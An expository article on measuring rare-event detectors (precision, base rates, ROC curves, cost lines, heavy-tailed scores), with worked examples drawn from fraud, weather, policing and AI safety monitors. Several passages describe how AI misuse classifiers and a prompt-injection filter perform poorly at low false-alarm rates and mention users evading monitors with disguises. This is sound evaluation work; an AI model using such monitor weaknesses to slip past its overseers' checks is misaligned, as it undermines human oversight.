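# Evaluating rare-event detectors whose scores are skewed or heavy-tailed

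## What a rare-event detector does and how its errors are counted

A rare-event detector is a program or procedure that searches a large number of cases for the few in which an unusual event has occurred. Banks run detectors on card payments to find fraud, and security staff run them on computer logs to find break-ins. Weather services do much the same with radar and forecast data to issue tornado warnings. AI companies run monitors over conversations with their models to find people who want help with something dangerous.

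A typical detector gives each case a numerical score, which is higher the more suspicious the case looks. The operator picks a threshold, and any case that scores above it raises an alarm. An alarm may block a payment, sound a siren, or add the case to a queue for someone to review later.

To evaluate a detector, we need to know in which cases the event occurred and compare them with the alarms. A harmful case is one in which the event occurred, and a harmless case is one in which it did not. Statisticians call these positive and negative. "Harmful" is a technical term here, so a rainy day counts as harmful if the detector is meant to predict rain. There are many ways to summarize the comparison as a single number, most of which start from one small table. When harmful cases are very rare, the detector that scores best on one of these numbers may not score best on another.

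### The table of outcomes

Suppose a monitor reads a million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. At the threshold its operator has chosen, it raises an alarm on 80 of the harmful conversations and on 1% of the harmless ones. Every conversation falls into one of four cells.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 (hits) | 9,999 (false alarms) | 10,079 |
| No alarm | 20 (misses) | 989,901 (correct rejections) | 989,921 |
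| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Four ratios from this table come up again and again:

- The base rate, π, is the share of all cases that are harmful: 100 / 1,000,000, or 1 in 10,000.
- Recall is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm: 80 / 100 = 0.8. Other names for it are true positive rate and sensitivity.
- The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm: 9,999 / 999,900 = 1%.
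- Precision is the share of alarms that are harmful cases: 80 / 10,079, or about 0.8%.

If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor with a recall of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 1% flags about 125 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Accuracy, the share of all cases that the detector gets right, does not reflect this. The monitor's accuracy is 99.0%, lower than the 99.99% of a monitor that never raises an alarm. The forecast-verification guide of CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, explains that the most common category dominates the accuracy figure, and for rare weather that category is "no event".

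### Why precision depends on the base rate

Recall uses only the harmful column of the table, and the false-alarm rate uses only the harmless column. If the number of harmless conversations doubles and they are of the same kind as before, the false alarms also double and the false-alarm rate stays at 1%. In Hamel's example, a classifier keeps its recall of 0.90 and its false-alarm rate of 0.35 when the tester discards some of the harmless cases.

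Precision runs along a row, so it mixes the two columns, and their relative size matters. Writing R for recall and F for the false-alarm rate, the share of all cases that are hits is πR and the share that are false alarms is (1 − π)F. Hence

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

This is Bayes' theorem applied to alarms. It is often easier to think in odds. Dividing hits by false alarms gives

hits : false alarms = [π / (1 − π)] × [R / F].

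The factor R / F, which is 80 in the example, depends on the detector. The other factor, 1 to 9,999, is the ratio of harmful to harmless conversations, which does not. In the next table, the monitor and threshold stay the same, and only the number of harmful conversations among the million changes.

| Harmful conversations per million | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 400,000 | 5,000 | 98.8% |
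| 10,000 | 8,000 | 9,900 | 44.7% |
| 100 | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 8 | about 10,000 | 0.08% |

The situation in the top row can arise in practice, because harmful examples are hard to find and a developer who has collected some will often test on equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases. That developer could honestly report a precision of nearly 99% even though more than 99% of the monitor's alarms in use are false.

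People tend to misjudge how likely a positive result is to be correct, even when they have all the numbers. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) illustrates this with a medical test that is right for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy, for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. The paper then applies the same calculation to a small computer installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, of which 20 come from break-ins. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 and perfect recall, precision is 66%. Lowering recall to 0.7 only reduces precision to 58%, but raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%, even with perfect recall.

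The odds formula shows why precision for rare events depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. Raising recall from 0.7 to a perfect 1.0 multiplies R / F by about 1.4, and recall can go no higher. The false-alarm rate can keep falling toward zero, and lowering it a hundredfold multiplies R / F by a hundred. An operator who wants a given precision can use the formula to work out the false-alarm rate it requires.

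Recall does not depend on the base rate if the threshold and the kind of case stay fixed. In practice, either may change along with the base rate, which probably explains why CAWCR's guide describes the probability of detection, another name for recall, as very sensitive to how often the event occurs. Forecasters may grow more reluctant to predict an event they seldom see, and rare storms may be harder to predict. Similarly, if harmful conversations become ten times as common because a new trick for evading a monitor has spread, the trick, rather than the higher base rate, will lower the monitor's recall.

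### Names that mean more than one thing

Different fields arrived at these ratios separately, and the names collide. "Hit rate" is probably the worst case.

In signal detection, the study of how people and instruments pick out a signal from noise, "hit rate" means recall. Weather forecasting mostly follows this usage. According to Glahn (2004), Ian Mason built on John Swets's work to bring signal-detection methods into the meteorological literature in the early 1980s, and the terms "base rate", "hit rate" and "false alarm rate" later became prominent there. The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA, 2023), for example, defines the hit rate as hits divided by observed events.

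In studies of police searches, "hit rate" means precision. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) defines it as the proportion of searches that turn up contraband, and reports 22% for Hispanic drivers and 28% for white and black drivers. These studies use precision because it can be calculated from search records alone, whereas recall also depends on how many unsearched drivers were carrying contraband, which nobody knows.

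The comparison between groups rests on the economist Gary Becker's argument that if officers hold everyone to the same standard of evidence, searches of each group should succeed equally often. A lower hit rate for one group then suggests that officers are searching that group on weaker grounds. But the hit rate is the precision of the searches, which is an average over every case above the threshold, so two groups can face the same threshold and still differ in precision because one has more cases far above it. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) takes its title from this difficulty.

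Hit rate has a third meaning in recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. It is the share of queries for which at least one success appears among the top k suggestions. If a shop shows each of 1,000 customers ten products, and 300 customers find at least one they wanted, the hit rate at k = 10 is 0.3. A customer with five successes adds no more to the hit rate than a customer with one.

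Usage varies even within meteorology. RAMMB's *MCS Index Verification Statistics*, a page on forecasting large thunderstorm systems, lists "Hit Rate or Proportion Correct", which is accuracy, separately from the probability of detection. The monitor in the example therefore has a hit rate of 80%, 0.8% or 99%, depending on the definition used.

The false alarm rate is different from the false alarm ratio used in weather forecasting. The ratio divides false alarms by all alarms, so it equals one minus precision, while the rate divides false alarms by all harmless cases. In an invented year of forecasts in CAWCR's guide, 38 of the 120 rain forecasts were wrong and 260 days were dry. The ratio is 38 / 120 = 0.32 and the rate is 38 / 260 = 0.15. Rain is common in this example, and confusing the two measures would give a figure wrong by a factor of about two. For the monitor, the ratio is 99.2%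 and the rate is 1%.

Experts often confuse the false-alarm rate with the false-alarm ratio. *False alarms and close calls* gives the "false alarm rate" of US tornado warnings in 2003 as 0.76, meaning that about three in four warnings were not followed by a tornado. A true false-alarm rate of 0.76 would mean that forecasters had issued warnings on about three quarters of all occasions without a tornado. A later correction, *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), changed the term to "ratio". It also reported a survey of 26 articles in the American Meteorological Society's journals that used these terms, 10 of which used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions.

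The correction proposed renaming the rate "probability of false detection" and the ratio "probability of false alarm". This is not obviously an improvement, because in signal detection "probability of false alarm" means the rate. *Appendix C Verification Measures*, in the documentation for the forecast-checking software METplus, lists "False Alarm Rate (not Ratio)" in its table of synonyms.

Writers also use the terms "false alarm ratio" and "false alarm rate" inconsistently, so it is safest to check the denominator rather than rely on the name. JMA notes that some users compute the false alarm ratio by dividing false alarms by the total number of cases, which for the monitor would give 1.0% instead of 99.2%. Axelsson defines the false alarm rate as the share of harmless records that raise an alarm, but also writes of "a 50% false alarm rate of a total 100 alarms", which can only be a share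 of alarms.

Precision also has several other names, but they cause less trouble because they seldom mean anything else. It is called the positive predictive value in medicine and the success ratio in CAWCR's guide. Axelsson calls it the Bayesian detection rate. EUMeTrain's training page for forecasters, *False Alarm Ratio (FAR), Post AGreement (PAG) and False alarm rate (F)*, calls it "post-agreement" and notes that the measure is not widely used.

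### From one threshold to all of them

The table describes a detector at a single threshold. Lowering the threshold turns some misses into hits and some correct rejections into false alarms.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate over all thresholds. It starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that no case raises an alarm, and ends at the top right, where the threshold is so low that every case does. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random harmful case outscores a random harmless one, counting a tie as half. Scores that carry no information give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

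The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall over the same thresholds. When the base rate falls, this curve drops but the ROC curve doesn't change.

The same change of threshold moves a detector further along these curves for some score distributions than for others. Scores are skewed when most bunch together at one end of the scale and a minority trail off towards the other, as when a monitor gives nearly every conversation a score close to zero and a few much higher scores.

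Heavy-tailed is a stronger condition than skewed. A distribution is usually called heavy-tailed if its tail thins out more slowly than that of an exponential distribution, which is itself skewed. If scores follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, about one in 22,000 exceeds 10 and about one in 485 million exceeds 20. In a heavy-tailed distribution where the share of scores above x is 1/x² for any x above 1, one score in 100 exceeds 10 and one in 400 exceeds 20, so doubling the threshold from 10 to 20 removes only three quarters of the alarms.

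When events are rare, nearly all of the ROC curve describes thresholds that would produce too many false alarms for anyone to read. If the monitor's team can read 200 false alarms a day, which is a false-alarm rate of 0.02%, the usable part of the curve is the leftmost 0.02% of the horizontal axis. Suppose monitor A has a recall of 0.8 and monitor B a recall of 0.1 at false-alarm rates up to 0.1%. Between false-alarm rates of 10% and 60%, B's recall is higher than A's by 0.01, and everywhere else the two are equal.

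A's lead adds 0.7 × 0.001 = 0.0007 to its AUC. B's lead adds 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, about seven times as much, so B has the higher AUC. The two curves would be hard to tell apart on an ordinary plot. But at a threshold that gives 200 false alarms a day, A finds 80 of the 100 harmful conversations and B finds 10. B finds more than A only at thresholds where the team would have to read at least about 100,000 harmless conversations a day.

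## Stating the decision before measuring anything

In the last example, the choice between monitors A and B depended on how many false alarms the team could read. So before choosing a measure, an evaluator needs to know what an operator acts on when an alarm comes in, how common harmful cases are, how many false alarms the operator has time to read, and how bad each kind of error is.

### The alarm unit

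The alarm unit is the message, conversation, task or user that a single alarm covers. If a reviewer opens the whole conversation whenever any message in it scores above the threshold, the unit is the conversation, and the false-alarm rate per message will understate the reviewer's workload.

Suppose a harmless conversation gives the monitor n chances to raise an alarm, and each chance has probability p of producing one. The monitor stays silent on a single message with probability 1 − p. If the messages are independent, it stays silent on all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the false-alarm rate for the conversation is

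1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chances to alarm (n) | p = 5% | p = 1% | p = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 4.9% | 0.25% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 9.6% | 0.50% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 18.2% | 1.0% |

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the example of a monitor for AI agents that has a 5% false-alarm rate per message and therefore flags 40% of harmless ten-message conversations. Keeping the rate per conversation at 1% requires a rate per message of about 0.1%.

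Messages in one conversation share a writer and a topic, so they are rarely independent. Without independence, the false-alarm rate for the conversation can lie anywhere between p and np (or 100%, if np is larger). It equals p if false alarms always come together, as when one chemistry student sets off the monitor with every message, and np if no conversation ever contains two. False alarms usually cluster, so the true rate is usually below the figure in the table. An evaluator with whole conversations to test on can skip the formula and count the harmless conversations whose highest score exceeds the threshold.

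Hits compound in the same way. A monitor that catches 30% of harmful messages would catch 83% of conversations containing five such messages if each detection were independent. That figure is probably too optimistic, since a user who has found a disguise that works will keep using it.

Some detectors have hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm on each unit. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and produces a new score at every token (a word or part of a word) of the model's reply. One stray high score could block a harmless reply, so the method averages scores over neighbouring tokens. In network security, *RuleAutoPilot* (2026) counts a harmless recording of network traffic as a false alarm if it sets off any alert. The malware recordings in its test data contain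 about 100 connections each. If the harmless recordings contain a similar number, the false-alarm rate per recording could be up to 100 times the rate per connection.

Changing the unit also changes the base rate. If a million conversations come from 200,000 users, and 10 of those users are responsible for all 100 harmful conversations, the base rate is 1 in 10,000 for conversations and 1 in 20,000 for users.

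### The base rate in use

When harmful cases make up a larger share of the test set than of real traffic, the evaluator can calculate precision using recall and the false-alarm rate from the test set and π from the traffic the detector will face. Often π is uncertain by a factor of several, so it is worth computing precision for the lowest and highest plausible values. For rare events, an error of a factor of three in π changes the odds that an alarm is correct by the same factor.

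This correction works only if the harmless test cases resemble the harmless cases in use. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes an earlier version of Cunningham and colleagues' system, reports a false-alarm rate of 1.50% on the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam benchmark, and 26.05% on those in GPQA, a harder benchmark of graduate-level questions. The rate depends on what people ask, so a company whose customers are mostly chemists should expect a very different rate from one whose customers mostly want help with emails.

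Even on ordinary conversations, two systems with the same refusal rate on one dataset can have different rates on another. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, one system refused 0.073% of queries, almost twice the other's 0.038%.

The evaluator also has to decide in advance what counts as harmful. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the model's new cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests than before. It attributes part of the drop to a rule change that lets people use the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. Such a change can lower the false-alarm rate without making the classifier better at telling requests apart.

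### The false-alarm budget

An operator may state the budget as a number of alarms, or as a precision below which reviewers would stop taking alarms seriously. The formula for precision converts the second into a false-alarm rate. Setting precision equal to the wanted value P and multiplying out gives P(1 − π)F = πR(1 − P), where R is again recall and F the false-alarm rate. The highest false-alarm rate compatible with P is therefore

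F = πR(1 − P) / (P(1 − π)).

For π = 0.0001, R = 0.8 and P = 0.5, this comes to 0.00008, or 8 in 100,000. Counting gives the same answer. The monitor finds 80 harmful conversations a day, so if half its alarms are to be correct, it can raise only 80 false ones among nearly a million harmless conversations.

| Wanted precision | Highest false-alarm rate | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.072% | 720 |
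| 50% | 0.008% | 80 |
| 90% | 0.0009% | 9 |

The monitor's actual false-alarm rate of 1% is 125 times too high for a precision of 50%.

But recall also depends on the threshold. If the operator raises the threshold until the false-alarm rate is 0.008% and recall falls to 0.4, there will be 40 hits and 80 false alarms, and precision will be 33%. On the ROC plot, the points with precision P form a straight line through the bottom-left corner with slope P(1 − π) / (π(1 − P)). With a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and P = 0.5, the slope is 9,999. The detector can reach the target precision only if some part of its curve, beyond the corner, lies on or above this line. Setting R = 1 in the formula gives an upper limit on the false-alarm rate for any detector. At the same base rate, a detector whose false-alarm rate exceeds 1 in 9,999 cannot reach 50% precision, whatever its recall.

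Developers of AI systems work with budgets of roughly this size. Cunningham and colleagues' final system, which screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. It ran as a shadow deployment, scoring real traffic without acting on it. The 2025 version had refused 0.38%, which they say made it less practical to deploy.

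The 0.05% flag rate includes any flags on harmful queries, so the false-alarm rate is at most about 0.05%. A million queries would produce 500 flags. If one query in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught 80% of those (assumptions for this example, not Anthropic's figures), 80 of the 500 flags would be correct, a precision of 16%.

Anthropic announced in June 2026 that the safeguards on a later model, Claude Fable 5, trigger in less than 5% of sessions, a figure that looks a hundred times larger. The change of unit from queries to sessions probably explains only a small part of the gap. By the np bound, a rate of 0.05% per query gives a rate of at most 1% in sessions of 20 queries. Most of the rest presumably comes from the wider scope of Fable 5's classifiers, which cover cybersecurity and most of biology and chemistry.

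### What the errors cost

A budget limits false alarms without saying what a miss is worth. If the operator can put a cost on both errors, c_FN for a miss and c_FP for a false alarm, the expected cost per case is

π(1 − R)c_FN + (1 − π)F c_FP.

The first term is the chance that a case is harmful and the detector misses it, times the loss from a miss. The second is the chance that a case is harmless and the detector flags it, times the loss from a false alarm.

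Two points on the ROC plot have the same expected cost if the extra recall of one exactly pays for its extra false alarms, which means that π c_FN × (difference in R) = (1 − π)c_FP × (difference in F). Points of equal cost therefore lie on a straight line with slope

(1 − π)c_FP / (π c_FN).

Provost and Fawcett's *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* illustrates this with five harmless cases for each harmful one. If the two errors have equal costs, the slope is 5. If a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, the slope is 1/5. Among lines with the same slope, those further up and to the left have lower costs, so the lowest-cost threshold is where the best line that still reaches the curve touches it. If the curve has dents, the line touches its upper hull, the shape of a string stretched over the top, as *The VOROS* (2024) explains.

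With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the slope is 9,999 when the errors cost the same, so raising the false-alarm rate by 0.01 percentage points is worthwhile only if it raises recall from 0 to nearly 1. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the slope is still about 10. ROC curves are normally steepest at the left edge and flatten out, so a steep line touches them near that edge, which is why the left edge matters most for rare events.

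Suppose the monitor could also run at a stricter threshold, which would lower its recall from 0.8 to 0.6 and its false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.02%. The next table gives the daily loss, counting one false alarm as 1.

| | A miss costs 100 | A miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Strict threshold | 4,200 | 40,200 |
| Original threshold | 11,999 | 29,999 |

The original threshold is worse than having no monitor if a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, but it is the best of the three options if a miss is as bad as 1,000. The two thresholds perform equally well when a miss is as bad as about 490 false alarms. An operator may find it easier to judge whether a miss is worse than that than to choose an exact number. Net benefit, a measure from medicine, uses the same ratio to weigh misses against false alarms.

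For some harms, a miss is so much worse than a false alarm that the left edge is no longer the relevant part of the curve. In the running example, the slope falls below 1 once a miss is more than 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, and accepted many false alarms, because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Two months later Anthropic narrowed the classifier, which cut biology-related interventions by about 85% in the company's own tests.

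The harm a false alarm does depends on what the alarm triggers. Fable 5's classifiers pass a flagged request to a less capable model, which inconveniences a harmless user less than a refusal would. In the system of Cunningham and colleagues, a first stage that uses little compute sends about 5.5% of traffic to a more accurate second stage. That is 110 times the share that the whole system flags. The rate would be too high under a limit set for refusals, but it is acceptable here because the first stage refuses nobody.

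### Blocking, reviewing and comparing methods

When a detector blocks cases automatically, the false-alarm rate is the chance that a harmless user gets blocked. This rate is natural to cap because it does not depend on the base rate. The relevant measure is then recall at the highest false-alarm rate allowed, which statisticians call the Neyman-Pearson criterion. Provost and Fawcett show three classifiers under three such caps, and a different one performs best under each. Evaluators therefore need to choose the cap before comparing detectors, and they use held-out harmless cases to set the threshold that meets it.

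A team that can review K cases a day has a different limit, because hits and false alarms both take up its time. The relevant measure is the number of harmful cases among the K highest-scoring ones. Dividing that number by K gives precision, and dividing it by the total number of harmful cases gives recall. For a fixed K, both rank detectors in the same order, so the team doesn't need to choose between them.

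For rare events, a fixed K is close to a cap on the false-alarm rate. If K is 200 and 100 of the million conversations are harmful, the false-alarm rate is 0.01% if the monitor finds all 100 and 0.02% if it finds none. But if traffic doubles and the team stays the same size, the permitted rate halves. Provost and Fawcett point out that a change in the number of cases can be enough to change which detector is best. Costs still matter when the team has spare capacity. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) combines the equal-cost line with a limit on the number of cases. The limit applies when the lowest-cost threshold would raise more alarms than the staff can handle.

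A published result can be almost meaningless if it confuses blocking with review. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) audits a filter that looks for instructions attackers have hidden in material an AI system reads. The filter can deny a request or refer it to a person. For a single run, the audit gives a false-alarm rate of 11.70% and a recall of 94.77% under one convention, and 1.51% and 0.80% under another. These figures are consistent with the first convention counting referrals as alarms and the second counting only denials, which would mean that the filter blocks almost no attacks by itself.

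According to the audit, the filter also sent 68.5% of all traffic to a reviewer, which would rule it out of most deployments. But that share depends heavily on the proportion of attacks in the test set, which was about 70%, judging from the published numbers. If attacks were rare, the share would be close to the share of harmless records sent to a reviewer, which works out at about 10%. On the running example's traffic, that would still be 100,000 referrals a day.

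Researchers who compare methods without a planned deployment have no cap or K. Many use a measure that averages over the whole curve, such as AUC, and so implicitly assume how likely each condition is. One such measure is the area under a cost curve, which plots expected cost against operating conditions. The *Technical Note* (2011) quotes the method's inventors as saying that this area assumes all conditions are equally likely. Researchers usually know that this is false for a rare event.

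An example from Provost and Fawcett shows how an average such as AUC can hide a difference between detectors. Two detectors each rank 100 cases, half of them harmful. One puts 20 harmful cases at the top, the other puts 20 harmless cases at the bottom, and both order the rest at random. Both have an AUC of 0.7. Someone who can act on only 20 cases gets 20 harmful ones from the first detector and, on average, 12.5 from the second.

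A researcher who doesn't know the exact costs can often still give a range. In another of Provost and Fawcett's examples, a false alarm costs between $10 and $20 and a miss between $200 and $250. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, this puts the slope of the equal-cost line between about 400 and 1,000. If one detector is cheapest at every slope in that range, the researcher can choose it without knowing the exact costs. A detector that is cheapest at every possible slope is much rarer. In a study with Ron Kohavi, Provost and Fawcett found one for only one of the ten data sets.

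## Inspecting the scores for skew and heavy tails

When the equal-cost line has a slope in the hundreds, only a detector's highest scores matter, and those are the scores that skew and heavy tails affect most. Even so, a detector with badly skewed scores often doesn't need special measures, because many measures use the order of the scores and ignore the distances between them.

### Rescaling the scores

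A transformation of the scores is increasing if a higher score always gets a higher new value. Taking logarithms and exponentiating are both examples. If an operator applies the same increasing transformation to every score and to the threshold, the same cases raise alarms. Recall, the false-alarm rate and precision stay the same at every threshold, so the ROC and precision-recall curves don't change. Li and Yu (2026) prove in *Design-based causal inference for ROC curves* that an ROC curve estimated from ranks alone is identical to one estimated from the scores. They compare treated with untreated people in randomized experiments, but the same mathematics applies to harmful and harmless cases.

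Suppose a monitor's scores for harmless conversations follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). If its developer exponentiates them, scores of 2, 3 and 4 become about 7, 20 and 55. The new scores follow a lognormal distribution, which is heavy-tailed, but the monitor flags the same conversations if the developer exponentiates the threshold too. The units can also hide a heavy tail. Probability scores can't exceed 1, so they have no long upper tail, but converting them to odds turns 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 into 9, 99 and 999.

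Skew and heavy tails cause problems when a summary uses means and standard deviations, when harmful scores have a heavier or lighter tail than harmless ones, or when an evaluator wants to extrapolate beyond the highest scores in the test data.

The threshold also has to move with the scores. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) compares language models' ratings of interviewed people with their own answers to a depression questionnaire. Two of the models had almost the same AUC, 0.81 and 0.80. But across all the model configurations, the share of people flagged ranged from 0 to 100%, while about 30% had reported enough symptoms to count as cases. How much a model overrated people on average accounted for most of this variation. Near the middle of the range, a model flagged 13 more people in every 100 for each extra point of overrating. Raising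 every score by the same amount doesn't change the AUC, but it puts more people over a fixed threshold.

Asking a language model to grade on a different scale can give different results from converting its old grades to that scale. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on 13 numerical scales, then converted all the grades to a range of 0 to 100. On average, 14.2% of grades differed by more than 10 points from the grade on the 0-to-5 scale, and for a scale running from 0.74 to 1.48, 24.0% did. Some of these differences may preserve the order of the answers and so leave the AUC unchanged, but an evaluator can't assume this and should test a detector again after changing the scale in its prompt.

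### Means and standard deviations

Signal-detection researchers often summarize a detector by d′ ("d-prime"), the difference between the mean harmful score and the mean harmless score, divided by the standard deviation. If both classes are normal with the same standard deviation, the gap between a random harmful score and a random harmless one is itself normal, with mean d′ and standard deviation √2 in those units. The AUC is the chance that this gap is positive, so

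AUC = Φ(d′ / √2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. A monitor with a d′ of 1.19 therefore has an AUC of 0.80. In the next table, the developer exponentiates this monitor's scores x, and then tries exponentiating twice the scores. The two classes now have different standard deviations, and d′ uses their root mean square.

| Scores | d′ | AUC calculated from d′ | Actual AUC |
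|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1.19 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| exp(x) | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| exp(2x) | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

The monitor separates the conversations as well as before, but d′ has fallen by 85% because the few largest scores inflate the standard deviation more than they raise the mean.

Researchers can also compute d′ from a single threshold, as z(recall) − z(false-alarm rate), where z is the inverse of Φ. Transforming the scores doesn't change this version. It still assumes that some transformation would make the scores in both classes normal with equal standard deviations. If none would, d′ depends on the threshold.

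Pearson correlation, the usual measure of how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, is just as fragile. Suppose two monitors score 1,000 conversations. Their scores on 999 of them are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 1, but both give the last conversation a score of 50. The Pearson correlation is about 0.71, although the monitors agree on only one conversation. Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each score with its position in the order, is about 0.003.

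On real data, this difference can change which setting looks best. Son, Christensen and colleagues (2012), in *PageRank and rank-reversal dependence on the damping factor*, calculated PageRank, Google's measure of a web page's importance, for 281,903 pages at Stanford University. PageRank has an adjustable setting called the damping factor. Son and colleagues judged each value of this setting by its lowest correlation with the results at any other value. The best value was about 0.90 by Pearson correlation, but about 0.65 by Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations. PageRank scores are heavy-tailed, and Son and colleagues warn that outliers in such data strongly affect the Pearson correlation. Lombardo (2025), in *Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients*, cites earlier research that found Spearman's correlation typically less variable than Pearson's for heavy-tailed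 data.

For a rare-event detector, the most serious mistake of this kind is probably setting the threshold at the mean harmless score plus three standard deviations. If the scores are normal, 0.13% of harmless cases exceed that threshold. Standard lognormal scores have a mean of 1.65 and a standard deviation of 2.16, so the threshold is 8.13. The logarithm of 8.13 is 2.10, and 1.8% of harmless cases have a log score above that. On the running example's million conversations a day, an operator who assumed normal scores would expect about 1,350 false alarms but get 18,000.

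Other distributions can be further off in either direction. Cantelli's inequality allows up to 1 / (1 + k²) of cases to lie k or more standard deviations above the mean, which is 10% for k = 3. If harmless scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rule gives a threshold of 1.37 and the monitor never raises an alarm. If the share of scores above x is 1/x², the variance is infinite, so the sample standard deviation tends to keep growing as the operator adds data. An operator can avoid these problems by sorting the harmless scores and choosing the threshold that leaves the desired share above it.

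### Comparing the tails of the two classes

The ROC curve depends on how the tail of harmful scores compares with the tail of harmless scores, so a heavy harmless tail is not a problem in itself. A small drop in the threshold raises recall in proportion to the density of harmful scores at that point, and the false-alarm rate in proportion to the density of harmless scores. The slope of the ROC curve is therefore the harmful density divided by the harmless density. *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates* gives the same result for credit ratings, where the harmful cases are borrowers who default.

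Power-law tails make the comparison simple. Suppose that, for high thresholds t, the share of harmless scores above t is t^(−a) and the share of harmful scores above t is c·t^(−b). An operator who wants a false-alarm rate of F sets t^(−a) = F, which gives t = F^(−1/a). Substituting this into the harmful tail gives

recall = c·F^(b/a).

The power b/a is the tail exponent, γ, which is below 1 if harmful scores have the heavier tail. The extremal dependence index, which weather forecasters use to measure performance at a single threshold, relies on the same power law.

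Dividing recall by F gives R / F = c·F^(γ − 1), the factor that multiplies the base-rate odds in the formula for precision. If γ is below 1, this factor grows without limit as the threshold rises, so precision approaches 100% while recall falls. If γ equals 1, the factor stays at c, so raising the threshold misses more harmful cases without improving precision. If γ is above 1, precision falls as the threshold rises, because harmless cases make up a growing share of those above it.

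An ROC curve can follow a power law even when the scores are not heavy-tailed. *An overview of methods for receiver operating characteristic analysis* (2024) derives the same kind of curve from exponential scores. The curve has the same form because taking the logarithm of the scores doesn't change it, and the logarithm of a power-law score is exponential.

The direction of the scale matters, though. Suppose a fraud filter treats short gaps between card payments as suspicious, and the gaps are exponential, averaging an hour for honest customers and 15 minutes for thieves. The suspicious scores are then at the short end, where the exponential distribution has no tail. The same paper shows that the ROC curve in such a case is 1 − (1 − F)^α, where α is the ratio of the two averages, which is 4 in this example. This filter has an AUC of 0.80. The monitor with two normal distributions and a d′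 of 1.19 has the same AUC, as does a detector with recall = F^0.25, because the area under F^γ is 1 / (1 + γ). But the three have very different recalls at the low false-positive rates that matter for rare events.

| False-alarm rate | Power law, γ = 0.25 | Two normals, equal variance | Payment gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| 1% | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
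| 0.1% | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.0004 |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or about 1,000 false alarms a day in the running example, the power-law detector would find 18 of the 100 harmful conversations and the detector with normal scores would find 3. A detector with the payment filter's curve would find one every two or three days. The single-threshold version of d′ also fails here because its value changes with the threshold. For the power-law detector, it rises from 1.0 at a false-alarm rate of 50% to 1.4 at 10% and 2.2 at 0.1%.

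A wider spread of harmful scores can have a similar effect without a heavy tail. In an example from Li and Yu, one group's scores are standard normal and the other's are normal with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. The AUC is only 0.624, but recall at a false-alarm rate of 10% is 0.463, the same as for the normal detector in the table. At 0.1%, recall is 0.24, about eight times the normal detector's recall. The wide spread also gives some harmful cases very low scores, so at a false-alarm rate of 90%, recall is 0.777, which is worse than flagging cases at random.

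Gao tested a monitor on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which hidden instructions try to hijack AI agents, and found that it performed much worse at low false-alarm rates than its AUC of 0.92 would suggest. Two normal distributions of equal variance with that AUC would give a recall of about 0.64 at a false-alarm rate of 5%. At a threshold chosen in advance for that rate, the monitor detected none of the 38 harmful cases. The comparison is rough, because the AUC is calculated over separate attempts at a task, while the detection figure groups ten attempts into one case.

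### Estimating the left edge from data

If recall follows c·F^γ, halving the false-alarm rate multiplies recall by 2^(−γ). Li and Yu use this to estimate γ as

log₂(recall at F / recall at F/2).

Suppose 18 of 100 harmful test cases score above the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and 15 of them also score above the threshold for 0.05%. The estimate is log₂(18 / 15) = 0.26. A second count of 17 would have given 0.08, and a count of 13 would have given 0.47. The standard error is about 0.15 even if the evaluator has enough harmless cases to set both thresholds exactly.

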